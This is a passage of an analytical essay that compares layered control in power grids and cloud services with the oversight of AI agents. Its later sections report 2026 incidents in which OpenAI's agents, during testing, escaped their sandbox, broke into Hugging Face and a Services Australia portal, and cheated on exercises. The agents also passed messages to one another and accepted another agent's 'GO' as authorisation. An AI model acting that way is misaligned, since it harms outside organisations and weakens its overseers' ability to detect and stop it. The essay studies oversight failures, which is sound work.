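NIₐ is the power the area is sending to its neighbours, and NIₛ is the power it agreed to send. Fₐ and Fₛ are the actual and scheduled frequency. B, the frequency bias, is how strongly the area responds to a change in frequency, expressed as a negative number in MW per 0.1 hertz. The factor of 10 converts it to MW per hertz. I_ME corrects for meter errors. The computer raises the output of the area's generators when ACE is negative and lowers it when ACE is positive.

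Suppose two areas, North and South, have agreed to exchange no power. For each 0.1 hertz that the frequency falls, North's governors add 500 MW and South's add 1,500 MW. A 1,000 MW plant in North fails. Together the governors add 2,000 MW per 0.1 hertz, so the frequency falls by 0.05 hertz. North's governors cover 250 MW of the loss, and South's cover the other 750 MW, which flows north.

| Area | Power sent, compared with schedule | Frequency term | ACE |
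|---|---|---|---|
| North | −750 MW | −250 MW | −1,000 MW |
| South | +750 MW | −750 MW | 0 |

North's computer therefore raises output by exactly the amount North lost, and South's does nothing. As North's generators catch up, the frequency recovers and South's governors remove the extra output they had added. Neither control room has to phone the other or find out which plant failed.

Both terms are necessary. If South's computer used only the power it was sending, it would register 750 MW too much and cut its output in the middle of a shortage. If both computers used only the frequency, each would try to make up the whole loss, and together they would overshoot. Even with the right formula, a wrong bias causes conflict. If South's engineers set it at 1,000 MW instead of 1,500, its ACE would be +250 MW, and its computer would partly undo its governors' response.

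The difference in speed also matters. Governors finish most of their work in seconds, while secondary control adjusts generators over minutes, so it responds to a frequency that has settled. If it were as fast as the governors, it would react to swings they were already correcting, and the two could push the frequency back and forth. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes much the same split for AI in critical infrastructure, in which machines act alone where people are physically too slow, while people approve high-consequence steps such as restoring service and set the goals and limits throughout.

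The slower layers can fail without anyone noticing. In early 2018 the balancing area covering Serbia and Kosovo generated too little power for weeks because of a political dispute over who should make up the shortfall. Governors across Europe covered the gap and kept the power on, which hid the shortfall much as the pump hid the leak in Bainbridge's tank. But the average frequency fell to about 49.996 hertz, and many electric clocks, which keep time by counting the cycles, were running nearly six minutes slow by March.

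People have revised the standards several times. An older North American rule required each area's ACE to pass through zero at least once every ten minutes, which sometimes made generators change output without helping the frequency. Since 2016 a more flexible rule has mainly limited errors that push the frequency the wrong way, and an area may not exceed its limit for more than 30 minutes in a row. In 2014 federal regulators approved a minimum contribution from each area to primary control, after engineers found that the eastern grid's response had been weakening over the years. A computer that recalculates every few seconds cannot detect such a slow decline, because the response changes very little from one day to the next.

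### The North American blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) traces the blackout to FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. At 2:14 p.m. the software that sounded alarms in its control room failed. Computer staff later worked on the failed servers but did not tell the operators that they had failed, and the operators continued to take the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

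Between 3:05 and 3:42, three of the company's main lines disconnected after touching trees that it had allowed to grow too tall. Each was carrying less than its rated maximum. The power moved to smaller lines, which then failed, and at 4:06 another main line overloaded and disconnected. Within about seven minutes the failure had spread to New York and Ontario.

Neighbouring organisations each saw part of the problem. MISO, which monitored the reliability of FirstEnergy's region, had a program that estimated the condition of the whole network from measurements. An analyst had switched off its automatic runs to correct an error and forgot to switch them back on, and the program produced no usable result until about two minutes before the cascade. AEP, the utility to the south, and PJM, which monitored AEP's network, could see an overload on a line they shared with FirstEnergy, but their studies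 covered too little of FirstEnergy's network to anticipate it. MISO and PJM had no joint procedure for trouble near their common border.

The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 would have prevented the cascade. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to do this, and they had an hour after the first line failed, much longer than Rohde's argument would suggest. They were like Wiener's operator, who can stop the machine but does not know when to. Several people outside the control room phoned with partial information about the problem, but nobody put it together.

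This is the best evidence so far that oversight layers can fail because each sees only part of the problem. MISO and PJM did not obstruct FirstEnergy or slow anyone down, but they did not help either, because neither could see the whole area in trouble or order a remedy it did not know was needed.

### What mandatory standards changed

In 2003 the electricity industry's reliability standards were voluntary. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which wrote them, found that FirstEnergy had broken several but could not fine it. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory. Congress did so in 2005, and the first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Florida Power & Light later agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

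North America has not had another blackout on the scale of 2003, but this is only weak evidence that the standards work. Blackouts of roughly that scale happened twice in about 40 years, in 1965 and 2003. At that rate, there was nearly a 40% chance of having none in the 19 years after the standards took effect, even if the standards had made no difference.

On 8 September 2011, a technician's mistake disconnected a major power line in Arizona, and within eleven minutes about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico had no power. Mandatory standards had been in force for four years, but federal and industry investigators found that operators still had too little information about their neighbours' networks and had not planned for how they would affect one another.

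Voluntary advice did worse. After a cold spell in Texas in February 2011, investigators recommended that power plants prepare for winter, but no rule required it. In February 2021 freezing weather disabled a large part of the state's generation. Operators ordered utilities to cut off customers using up to 20,000 MW, and did so just in time. The grid's frequency had been below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes, and after nine minutes many plants would have disconnected automatically. So people can save a grid by hand if they have a few minutes, a clear number to watch and a rehearsed response. Some of the power cuts also shut down equipment that supplied gas to power plants, which prolonged the shortage. Regulators have since made winter preparation mandatory.

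### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Operators in 2003 did too little because they did not know what was happening. In Spain in 2025, operators saw a problem and fixed it by following an agreed procedure, but doing so made another problem worse.

The blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a 49-member expert panel under EU rules, and the panel published its final report in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings, this was the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

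Control of voltage is harder to share than control of frequency because voltage differs from place to place, and distant equipment does little to correct it. Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Nearby voltage rises when equipment produces reactive power and falls when equipment absorbs it. Bialek, an electrical engineer at Imperial College London, explains in the presentation *Iberian blackout* (2026) that a heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one produces it. Taking load off the lines therefore raises the voltage.

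In the half hour before the collapse, the grid began to oscillate twice, with power surging rhythmically between regions:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | A first oscillation, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | A second oscillation, with Iberia swinging against eastern Europe |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise in many places, and large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW |
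| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, losing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, losing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France disconnect |

The first oscillation came from the power electronics of generators in southern Spain, and Bialek attributes it to faulty controls at a solar plant. The second was a familiar one that sometimes affects the whole European grid. The Spanish and French operators followed a common protocol for oscillations. They reduced Spain's exports to France, and Spain reconnected internal lines, ten of them according to Bialek. S&P Global reports that they also switched a direct-current link between the two countries to a fixed flow. The oscillations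 died down.

Both of the main steps reduced the power each Spanish line carried, so the lines absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose, though it was still within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. They reconnected some, but at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, and people had to decide to switch on the rest and then do it.

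From then on, each loss of generation pushed the voltage up and made the next loss more likely. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. Suppose a solar farm producing 100 MW absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If its output falls to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 units, and if it disconnects, it absorbs none. In both cases the voltage rises, even if it is already too high.

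The grid lost step with Europe 79 seconds after the rise began, too soon for anyone to diagnose the problem and intervene by hand. Operators had about ten minutes between the end of the second oscillation and the rise, but pv magazine reports that they had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid required and what generators supplied. EPRI, a research institute funded by the electricity industry, thinks the operators treated the symptoms of the oscillations and never resolved their cause. Leaving the oscillations alone would also have been dangerous, since a growing oscillation can break a grid apart.

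The last safeguard automatically cuts off some customers when frequency falls too far, to restore the balance between supply and demand. It worked as designed. But Bialek points out that the cuts also took load off the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose again and more generators disconnected. Cutting off customers at this pre-set limit would have helped in a shortage of generation, the most common emergency.

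Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that, in the panel's simulations, more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the stored energy of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Iberia's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's. Critics of renewable energy had often blamed a lack of inertia.

### What the Spanish rules required

The main rule on voltage, operating procedure 7.4, dated from 2000. It required conventional plants, such as gas and nuclear ones, to supply or absorb reactive power according to a reference value at least 75% of the time. It did not specify how quickly they had to respond when the voltage changed, so a plant could comply and still be no help in a sudden emergency. Plants that fell short faced no financial consequences. The panel found that several large generators met the reference less than 75% of the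 time, though some may have had exemptions.

Industry associations quoted by Strategic Energy say the law did not allow renewable plants to help control voltage at the time. So on a morning when wind and sun supplied about 70% of Spain's generation, the few conventional plants in operation had to control it. Bialek counts ten, mostly in the centre and north, while much of the solar power came from the south-west.

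Other limits left too little room between normal operation and disconnection. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, while the usual European ceiling is 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age, and some had protective settings that disconnected them at lower voltages. Separate owners had chosen those settings to protect their own equipment. As with the trading firms in the 2010 flash crash, each disconnection made sense for the owner, but together they removed generators the system needed.

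The panel recommended that generators respond to voltage directly, that reactors switch on automatically, and that Spain adopt the 420-kilovolt ceiling. These recommendations are voluntary. Spain had already revised procedure 7.4 in June 2025, six weeks after the blackout, to let renewable plants help control voltage.

### The claim about AI

In *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) present the blackout as an AI failure. They describe the Spanish grid as having "extensive AI integration" and say that AI systems meant to support stability gave no early warning, but they do not identify any AI system that failed. The panel's briefing and ENTSO-E's official summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, do not mention AI. They list oscillations, reactive power, protective settings, manual switching and rules as causes. Xiao and colleagues also write that the loss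 of about 15 gigawatts in five seconds triggered the event, but the panel found that a loss of about 2.5 gigawatts over more than a minute came first.

The grid's automatic equipment followed its settings, but the settings were wrong for the situation. This is relevant to any autonomous system, whether or not it uses AI.

### Who disputes the blame

The panel had no mandate to assign liability, and nearly everyone involved blames someone else. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, says that power plants failed to meet their obligations. The plants' owners say Red Eléctrica knew about the voltage problems, according to El Món's *La CNMC sanciona a Naturgy, Iberdrola, Endesa y Repsol por el apagón*. Red Eléctrica also blames the regulator, the CNMC, for leaving procedure 7.4 out of date. Cándido reports in *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables sector to sanctioning proceedings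 for 2025 blackout* that the CNMC's head rejects this and says there were "sufficient" mechanisms for controlling voltage, while Red Eléctrica's president accuses the CNMC of a conflict of interest. Her complaint has some merit, since the regulator is judging a failure in which its own rules are at issue. The panel had a similar but smaller problem because its members included one expert from Red Eléctrica and three from the CNMC, although experts from Austria and Hungary led it.

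The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the outage raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewables and its plan to close nuclear plants, while the government and some experts deny that these exposed the grid to a blackout. The panel's findings do not fully support either side. Renewable plants were central to the cascade, but mostly because of how the rules required them to operate. In Portugal, where renewable plants must help to control voltage, there were no disconnections until the collapse spread from Spain.

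In April 2026 Spain's competition watchdog, the CNMC, began opening disciplinary cases over the 2025 blackout, and by May there were 66. González (2026), in *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*, reports that the CNMC says the cases do not in themselves attribute the blackout to the companies, because its origin was "multifactorial". The CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and will leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reports that the first proposed fines are for minor infringements, with a maximum of €600,000. According to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026), only three cases are in the most serious category, against Red Eléctrica's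 parent company, the utility Iberdrola and a nuclear operator.

The regulator has also given Red Eléctrica conflicting incentives. After the blackout the operator kept more conventional plants running to hold the voltage steady, and by April 2026 it put the cost of its measures at €666 million. In November, Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) reported that the CNMC had cut the operator's performance payment for 2025 by 84%, because it had used so much gas to stabilise the grid and because its forecasting was poor. The poor forecasting may make the cut fair, but an operator that expects to lose money for being cautious has a reason to be less cautious.

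People restored the grid fairly quickly by hand. Portugal had power everywhere soon after midnight, and Spain's transmission network was fully restored by about four in the morning. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports that the CNMC called the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had tested the whole process beforehand. Some plants meant to restart the grid were unavailable, so operators had to use others. The connection to France made up for several of these failures, because crews could rebuild parts of the network from a grid that was still running.

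### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

A cloud service also has layers of control, but most are software, and one company usually owns them all. That removes disputes between organisations but leaves the technical question of whether one safeguard can disable everything else.

Each request to Google Cloud passes through a program called Service Control, which checks whether the customer has permission and is within its quota. It runs separately in each region so that a fault in one won't spread to the others. According to Google's incident report, on 29 May 2025 engineers added code for a new kind of quota check and released it region by region as a precaution. But the new code ran only when someone created a policy that used it, and nobody had done so yet, so the gradual release didn't test it.

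On 12 June a policy change with blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed worldwide. For several hours, customers could not use many Google products or other companies' products that relied on them.

The engineers who wrote the check had included a switch to turn it off. Google reported that staff started work within two minutes, found the cause within ten and had used the switch everywhere within about forty. Most regions then recovered. In Iowa, the largest region, the copies of Service Control all restarted at once and overloaded the database they read from. Engineers had to slow the restarts, and recovery there took up to two hours and forty minutes. Google's public status page depended on the same systems, so the company could not post its first notice for almost an hour.

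Google had separated its regions carefully, but it copied policies between them instantly, so a blank field caused a common-cause failure. Google released the code gradually, but not the data that the code read. A sensible limit would be to send policy changes to one region first and wait, and Google promised to do something similar.

Google also promised to redesign Service Control so that requests go through if a check fails. Engineers call this failing open, and it is right for a quota, where the worst result is a customer who uses too much for an hour. For permissions, it could let strangers read private files. The same choice applies to McCann's gateway, which checks every action an agent takes. If the retailer's gateway crashes at midnight, blocking everything would leave the shops without milk, while letting everything through would leave the agent without limits until morning. The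 retailer could let through small orders from familiar suppliers and block the rest.

### Amazon, 20 October 2025

Amazon's outage began in its most heavily used group of data centres, in northern Virginia. DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services rely on, failed first. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns the addresses of the machines to contact.

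Amazon's own account of the event describes two kinds of program that kept this record up to date. A planner regularly wrote a new list of addresses, and programs called enactors put the newest list into the directory. Amazon ran three enactors in separate locations so that the work would continue if one failed. The fault arose from an unlucky sequence:

1. One enactor checked that its list was newer than the current one, and then ran into unusual delays.
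2. The planner produced several newer lists, and a second enactor quickly installed one of them.
3. The delayed enactor resumed and, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new list with its old one.
4. The second enactor started its routine clean-up, which deleted lists that were many versions old. One of these was the list now in use.

The fault left the directory entry empty, so no program could find the database. It also blocked every enactor from installing another list, so people had to repair the entry by hand. Engineers identified the directory as the source in about 50 minutes and restored the entry after about two hours and forty minutes.

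Three programs that can each rewrite a record can contradict one another, as the controller and the collision warning did at Überlingen. Amazon had a rule that the newest list took precedence, but the enactor checked this only once, at the start, and made its change much later. Combining the check and the change in a single step would have prevented the fault, and so would a limit that never allowed the directory entry to be empty.

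The repair exposed two more problems. Amazon's system for renting out servers had lost track of many machines while the database was missing. When the database returned, the system tried to renew its records of all of them at once, fell behind and had to start again. Amazon had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. The second problem involved a safeguard, the automatic health checks that remove servers that do not respond properly. The checks also removed new machines whose network settings had not arrived yet, and they kept removing capacity and putting it back. Service improved after engineers switched off the automatic removal. Full recovery took over 14 hours, and Amazon then disabled the planner and enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault.

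### What made a layer help or harm

In these cases, the number of layers matters less than whether each layer's design accounts for its effects on the others. Dozens of companies jointly keep a grid's frequency stable every day, while Google's outage came from a single service owned by one company. The ACE formula accounts for these effects through its frequency term, so South's computer does not count its governors' help as an error. Neither the protocol for damping oscillations nor automatic load-shedding had anything comparable for voltage.

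The retailer could easily create the same conflict. Suppose one program cancels small orders to save on delivery, and another places rush orders when shelves run low. Each cancellation then leads to a more expensive rush order. The retailer could avoid this by giving the second program a list of cancellations, or by letting only one program decide order sizes.

The time available for a human response also varied a great deal:

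| Case | Time in which people could have prevented the worst | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | About an hour after the first line failed | Lines disconnected automatically, which saved the rest of the grid, and crews restored power over several days |
| Iberia, 2025 | About ten minutes after the second oscillation | Lines to France disconnected, and crews restored power within 16 hours |
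| Google, 2025 | Seconds | Engineers used an off switch that they had built beforehand |
| Amazon, 2025 | Almost none | Engineers repaired the record by hand and switched off automatic programs |

At Google and Amazon, people were far too slow to prevent the failure but could end it within hours by disabling the faulty safeguard while the rest of the system kept running. Data and machines were mostly intact, so they could safely return to the previous state. Crews can't do this with a collapsed grid and have to rebuild it piece by piece. This is probably why a cloud company can rely more on quick repair, while a grid operator needs better limits beforehand.

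These cases give limited support to Frimpong. Missing signatures or disputes between committees did not delay a stop in any of them. The nearest examples are the lack of a joint procedure between MISO and PJM in 2003, and the 25 years Spain took to revise its voltage rule while the operator, the regulator and the plant owners each held part of the responsibility. Both involved a gap between authorities, and the remedy was a shared rule. The sample is also biased, because all four cases were chosen for having gone badly wrong, and engineers rarely publish reports when a second safeguard catches what the first one missed.

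## Does the record carry over to AI agents?

Google's engineers ended most of their outage by switching off one faulty check, which then stayed off. An AI agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way round it, so a fix that works on an ordinary program may not work on an agent. Two incidents in 2026 offer some evidence, as in both OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' computers during internal training or testing, although nobody had told them to.

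### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were supposed to be solving cybersecurity exercises without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), unauthorised activity began two months earlier, while the company was training several research models, including the one mainly responsible.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
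|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents | Nothing, because nobody had noticed |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May |
| 4 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day and began repairs |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI finished rebuilding the service and went back to testing |
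| 11 July | Broke into Hugging Face's main systems | Hugging Face began to respond |
| 13 July | Turned to OpenAI's own networks | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | Continued inside OpenAI | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | Took control of a group of research computers | An alert went off at OpenAI, and staff began stopping the tests |
| 21 July | None known | OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own |

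Hugging Face shut the agents out within two days of the agents entering its main systems. It did not know whose they were, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it went to law enforcement. But it could protect only its own computers. Only OpenAI could switch the agents off, and it started to do so six days after Hugging Face had shut them out.

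How slow OpenAI was depends on what counts as detection. If it means the alert of 19 July, the response delay was short, because staff began stopping the tests that day, but the intervention interval was long, because the agents had first reached the internet without permission 54 days earlier. If detection means the team noticing something in late May, the response delay was more than seven weeks. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the agents' messages or understand why they mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, or failed to act on, several warning signs. Knight Capital similarly missed warnings in 97 unread emails.

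### What carries over from markets and grids

Like trading programs and generators, AI agents are fast, work in large numbers, and affect one another. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents in the breach took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, or two or three a minute over the four or five days its records cover, which is too many for a person to approve. Knight's router, by comparison, made about 1,500 trades a second.

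At Knight, a 45-minute delay was far too long. At Hugging Face, people who noticed an attack at the weekend could still end it on the Monday, but by then the agents had taken credentials from the company's servers in four regions. People had time to limit the harm but not to prevent it, so their position was closer to that of the grid operators in 2003 than to that of anyone facing a flash crash.

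The programs in the flash crash affected one another only through prices and trading volume, but the agents communicated directly. They had separate tasks, but when one found a way to get further, it told the others, and some began to divide the work between them. The deviation reinforced itself, because each discovery gave other agents more reason to read the shared messages. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. The company did not estimate how quickly this communication doubled, so nobody can use this case to work out how often people should have checked.

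The record on limits that were never connected to the system also carries over to AI agents. Knight had a $2 million limit that could not stop its router. OpenAI had programs that flagged signs of trouble in an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. These programs monitored many of OpenAI's training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI also ran the tests without the instructions and checks that surround the version it sells. In an evaluation it built after the attack, restoring the commercial version's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold.

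### What does not carry over

The outage in early July is the strongest evidence that agents are different. OpenAI's security team treated it as an ordinary security problem. Staff removed the exposed credentials, closed a route they knew about and rebuilt the service, which also happened to delete the agents' messages. By the day they finished, the agents had found another way onto the internet and were leaving messages again.

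At Amazon and Google, people could fix the fault and return to normal, though recovery was slow. Here the security team fixed one fault, but the agents could use many others, and only stopping the tests could remove what drove them to look for faults. Similarly, if the retailer's agent got round the ceiling on orders by splitting a large order into small ones, a rule against splitting orders would be a weak repair. It would be better to pause the agent first and find out why it tried to place the larger order.

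An unreachable goal makes this worse. The test had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. Those 198 made up 22% of the exercises but 93% of the ones the agents discussed with one another. Knight's router sent the same kind of wrong order all morning, whereas agents that were stuck tried increasingly risky approaches. OpenAI also found that the agents behind the attack had used an unusually large amount of reasoning effort, so a cap on effort per exercise would probably have prevented much of the trouble. But a cap also makes a test of a model's best performance less informative. OpenAI says it is now training agents to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken or impossible.

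Trading programs and generators mostly do not learn from day to day, although the simulated traders in the research by Dou and colleagues did. OpenAI found that its model tried to probe the systems around it more often as training went on, and that training had rewarded some of these attempts. Traders themselves do learn, so market regulators have long had to allow for reactions such as the magnet effect. Grid engineers have not had to, because generators do not try to avoid being disconnected. But unlike a stock exchange, which does not teach its traders to evade halts, a developer can accidentally teach its agents bad habits, and it then has to retrain them as well as repair the limit.

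The agents also reacted to checks. Most had already obtained the right answer to their exercise by cheating. They had read about the test online and believed that its scoring program also checked how they had found the answer, so some went on attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy it. OpenAI's version contained no such check. A rule can therefore change what an agent does even if it exists only in the agent's reasoning, a problem that doesn't arise with price bands.

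OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the agents hid from its monitors. When the company later ran the monitors over the records, the monitors were very good at flagging what had happened. This is reassuring only as long as an agent's written reasoning continues to reflect what it does.

In an episode with no parallel in the other cases, an agent about to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face wrote that its task did not cover this, and paused. Another agent posted the word "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. Baum and colleagues' scheme needs an agent to recognise an unusual case and hand it to a person. This agent recognised the case, as did others that declined to join in, which Knight's router could not have done. But no person was there to receive the question, and the agent accepted an answer from another agent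 that had no authority to give one. If the retailer's agent may ask for permission, the checking program should confirm that the answer came from the night manager.

### The Medicare portal

The other incident happened in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, but came to light later. OpenAI was training an experimental model by giving it research questions. One was how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). When the agent had trouble finding the answer, it gained non-public access to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read internal files there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

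*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, by the Australian Computer Society, reconstructs the dates from nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages that became public in November. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
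| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 24 September | The public finds out | 97 |

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that investigators would also ask why government systems had not detected it. OpenAI found it only because the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to review billions of training and test runs. Other developers have since run similar searches. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a parliamentary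 hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of records and found no comparable case on Australian sites.

OpenAI took about 30 days after finding the breach to tell anyone in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI had told Hugging Face within two days of its own alert, but that attack was already public and Hugging Face was looking for the culprit. According to an email in the Australian documents, news reports in September said that OpenAI had promised to publish incidents within six business days of their being ready for disclosure, or twelve if they needed a minor investigation. Thirty days would exceed even the longer limit if OpenAI counted from the discovery.

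The email then waited almost 36 hours. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, but OpenAI had written to a mailbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. A weekend followed, and throughout that time anyone else who discovered the same weakness could have used it.

The first notice was also incomplete. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, and officials repeated this in an 18 September briefing for the minister that rated the incident "low impact". Ten days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and IT-Online's account of that statement lists credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The officials had to judge the incident's severity mostly from what the company told them.

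Nine days passed between the email and the call to the Prime Minister's office, and nobody had consulted the AI Safety Institute, a government body set up that year to deal with such risks. This apparent fragmentation of control did not delay the shutdown, because Services Australia needed nobody's consent to take its own portal offline. It did so about half an hour after informing the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's digital intelligence agency. The delay came from the mailbox, the weekend and the time taken to confirm the weakness.

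Before it reached Services Australia, the agent tried to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but access controls set in advance stopped it. It then moved on to a site whose controls failed. Similarly, sellers in the flash crash sent their orders to exchanges without the NYSE's slowdowns. One organisation's good limits may divert an agent to an organisation with worse ones, so a limit at the source is more useful than a limit at any single destination.

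### Oversight by separate teams

The officials at Services Australia had to work out in a few days who should know about an agent. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) asked whether public bodies are organised to oversee agents at all. They reviewed the literature and interviewed six German officials from six agencies (three federal, two state and one municipal).

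The officials described a system with strong checks before a launch and few afterwards. Data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility each had a dedicated unit or officer, often with the power to veto a project. Project teams went to these units when a project changed, for example to use a new kind of data or add a feature. The officials generally did not think of governance as continuing after a project was approved. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI specifically. Relations between project teams and the units were often adversarial, and some teams scaled back their plans before the units saw them.

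Schmitz and colleagues conclude that separate teams and event-triggered reviews "likely cannot" fully guarantee continuous oversight of agents, because consulting another unit already takes a lot of time and effort, and agents produce events far more often than ordinary projects do. If one in a hundred of the retailer's 29,000 quarterly actions required half an hour with the legal department, the consultations would take 145 hours, or nearly four weeks of one lawyer's time. The other 99% of actions would still have no reviewer.

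Schmitz and colleagues want agencies to give much of the oversight to the staff whose work the agents support, with some central coordination. Officials who had worked in teams that combined compliance experts with the people running the project reported more success. But they also said that staff outside the digital units were overloaded and saw extra oversight duties as a burden. Schmitz and colleagues accept that agents may influence their overseers' judgement. Tired users already approve much of what an agent proposes.

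The evidence is thin for such a general claim. All six officials came from a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, all worked in Germany, and they mostly described ordinary digital projects, so the conclusion about agents is an inference. It is plausible, and the Medicare case fits it, because checking a mailbox once a day can delay intervention by up to a day, however many analysts are on duty nearby. The findings also complicate Frimpong's picture of oversight without power, because these units had real vetoes, though they could use them only before launch.

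### How slowly the rules move

Australia responded quickly by the standards of governments. On 24 September, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review, which was to recommend reporting duties, escalation pathways and any changes to criminal law. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November.

The recommendation on reporting is weaker than the headlines about it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the recommendation is that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, and the review's findings remain unpublished. Albanese has gone further and said that companies will have to report. Infobae reports that the government's announcement gave no deadlines or penalties and did not define when a model is out of control.

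In September the minister responsible hoped to introduce the bill before the end of the year. By November the plan was to introduce it in 2027, as The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports. Until it passes, companies decide for themselves whether to report a breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to Parliament when they said they would welcome a legal duty to report. Any law about the agent's act will therefore come more than six months after it. OpenAI's agents had reached at least four Australian government sites before ministers heard about any of them.

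The EU wrote its rules before these incidents but has delayed the ones on human control. Besides requiring a stop button, the AI Act requires that people be able to understand and override high-risk systems. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Keeping the original date would have made little difference to OpenAI's agents, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, and both incidents happened at that stage. The duties would probably not cover the retailer's purchasing agent either, because it would not count as high-risk.

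A reporting law would mainly help the victims. With one in place, Services Australia would have learned about the weakness in August, and OpenAI might have had a reason to search its records sooner. The law could not have stopped the agent, which had finished its work in the portal long before anyone at OpenAI knew of it.

### Who can stop an agent

Developers, governments and outside researchers have responded with measures meant to make oversight more continuous. Some give people a new way to stop an agent, while others add another party to inform.

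| Measure | What it changes | Who can stop an agent because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking live internet access during research tasks | Agents see saved copies of web pages | Nobody has to, if the block holds |
| Monitors that read agents' reasoning and page staff | People find out sooner | OpenAI's researchers and security engineers |
| A time limit for responding to severe alerts | People act sooner once they know | The same staff |
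| A pause in training | The activity stops altogether | OpenAI's management |
| Evaluators from outside who work in the laboratory | Outsiders see problems as they happen | Nobody new, unless the agreement says so |
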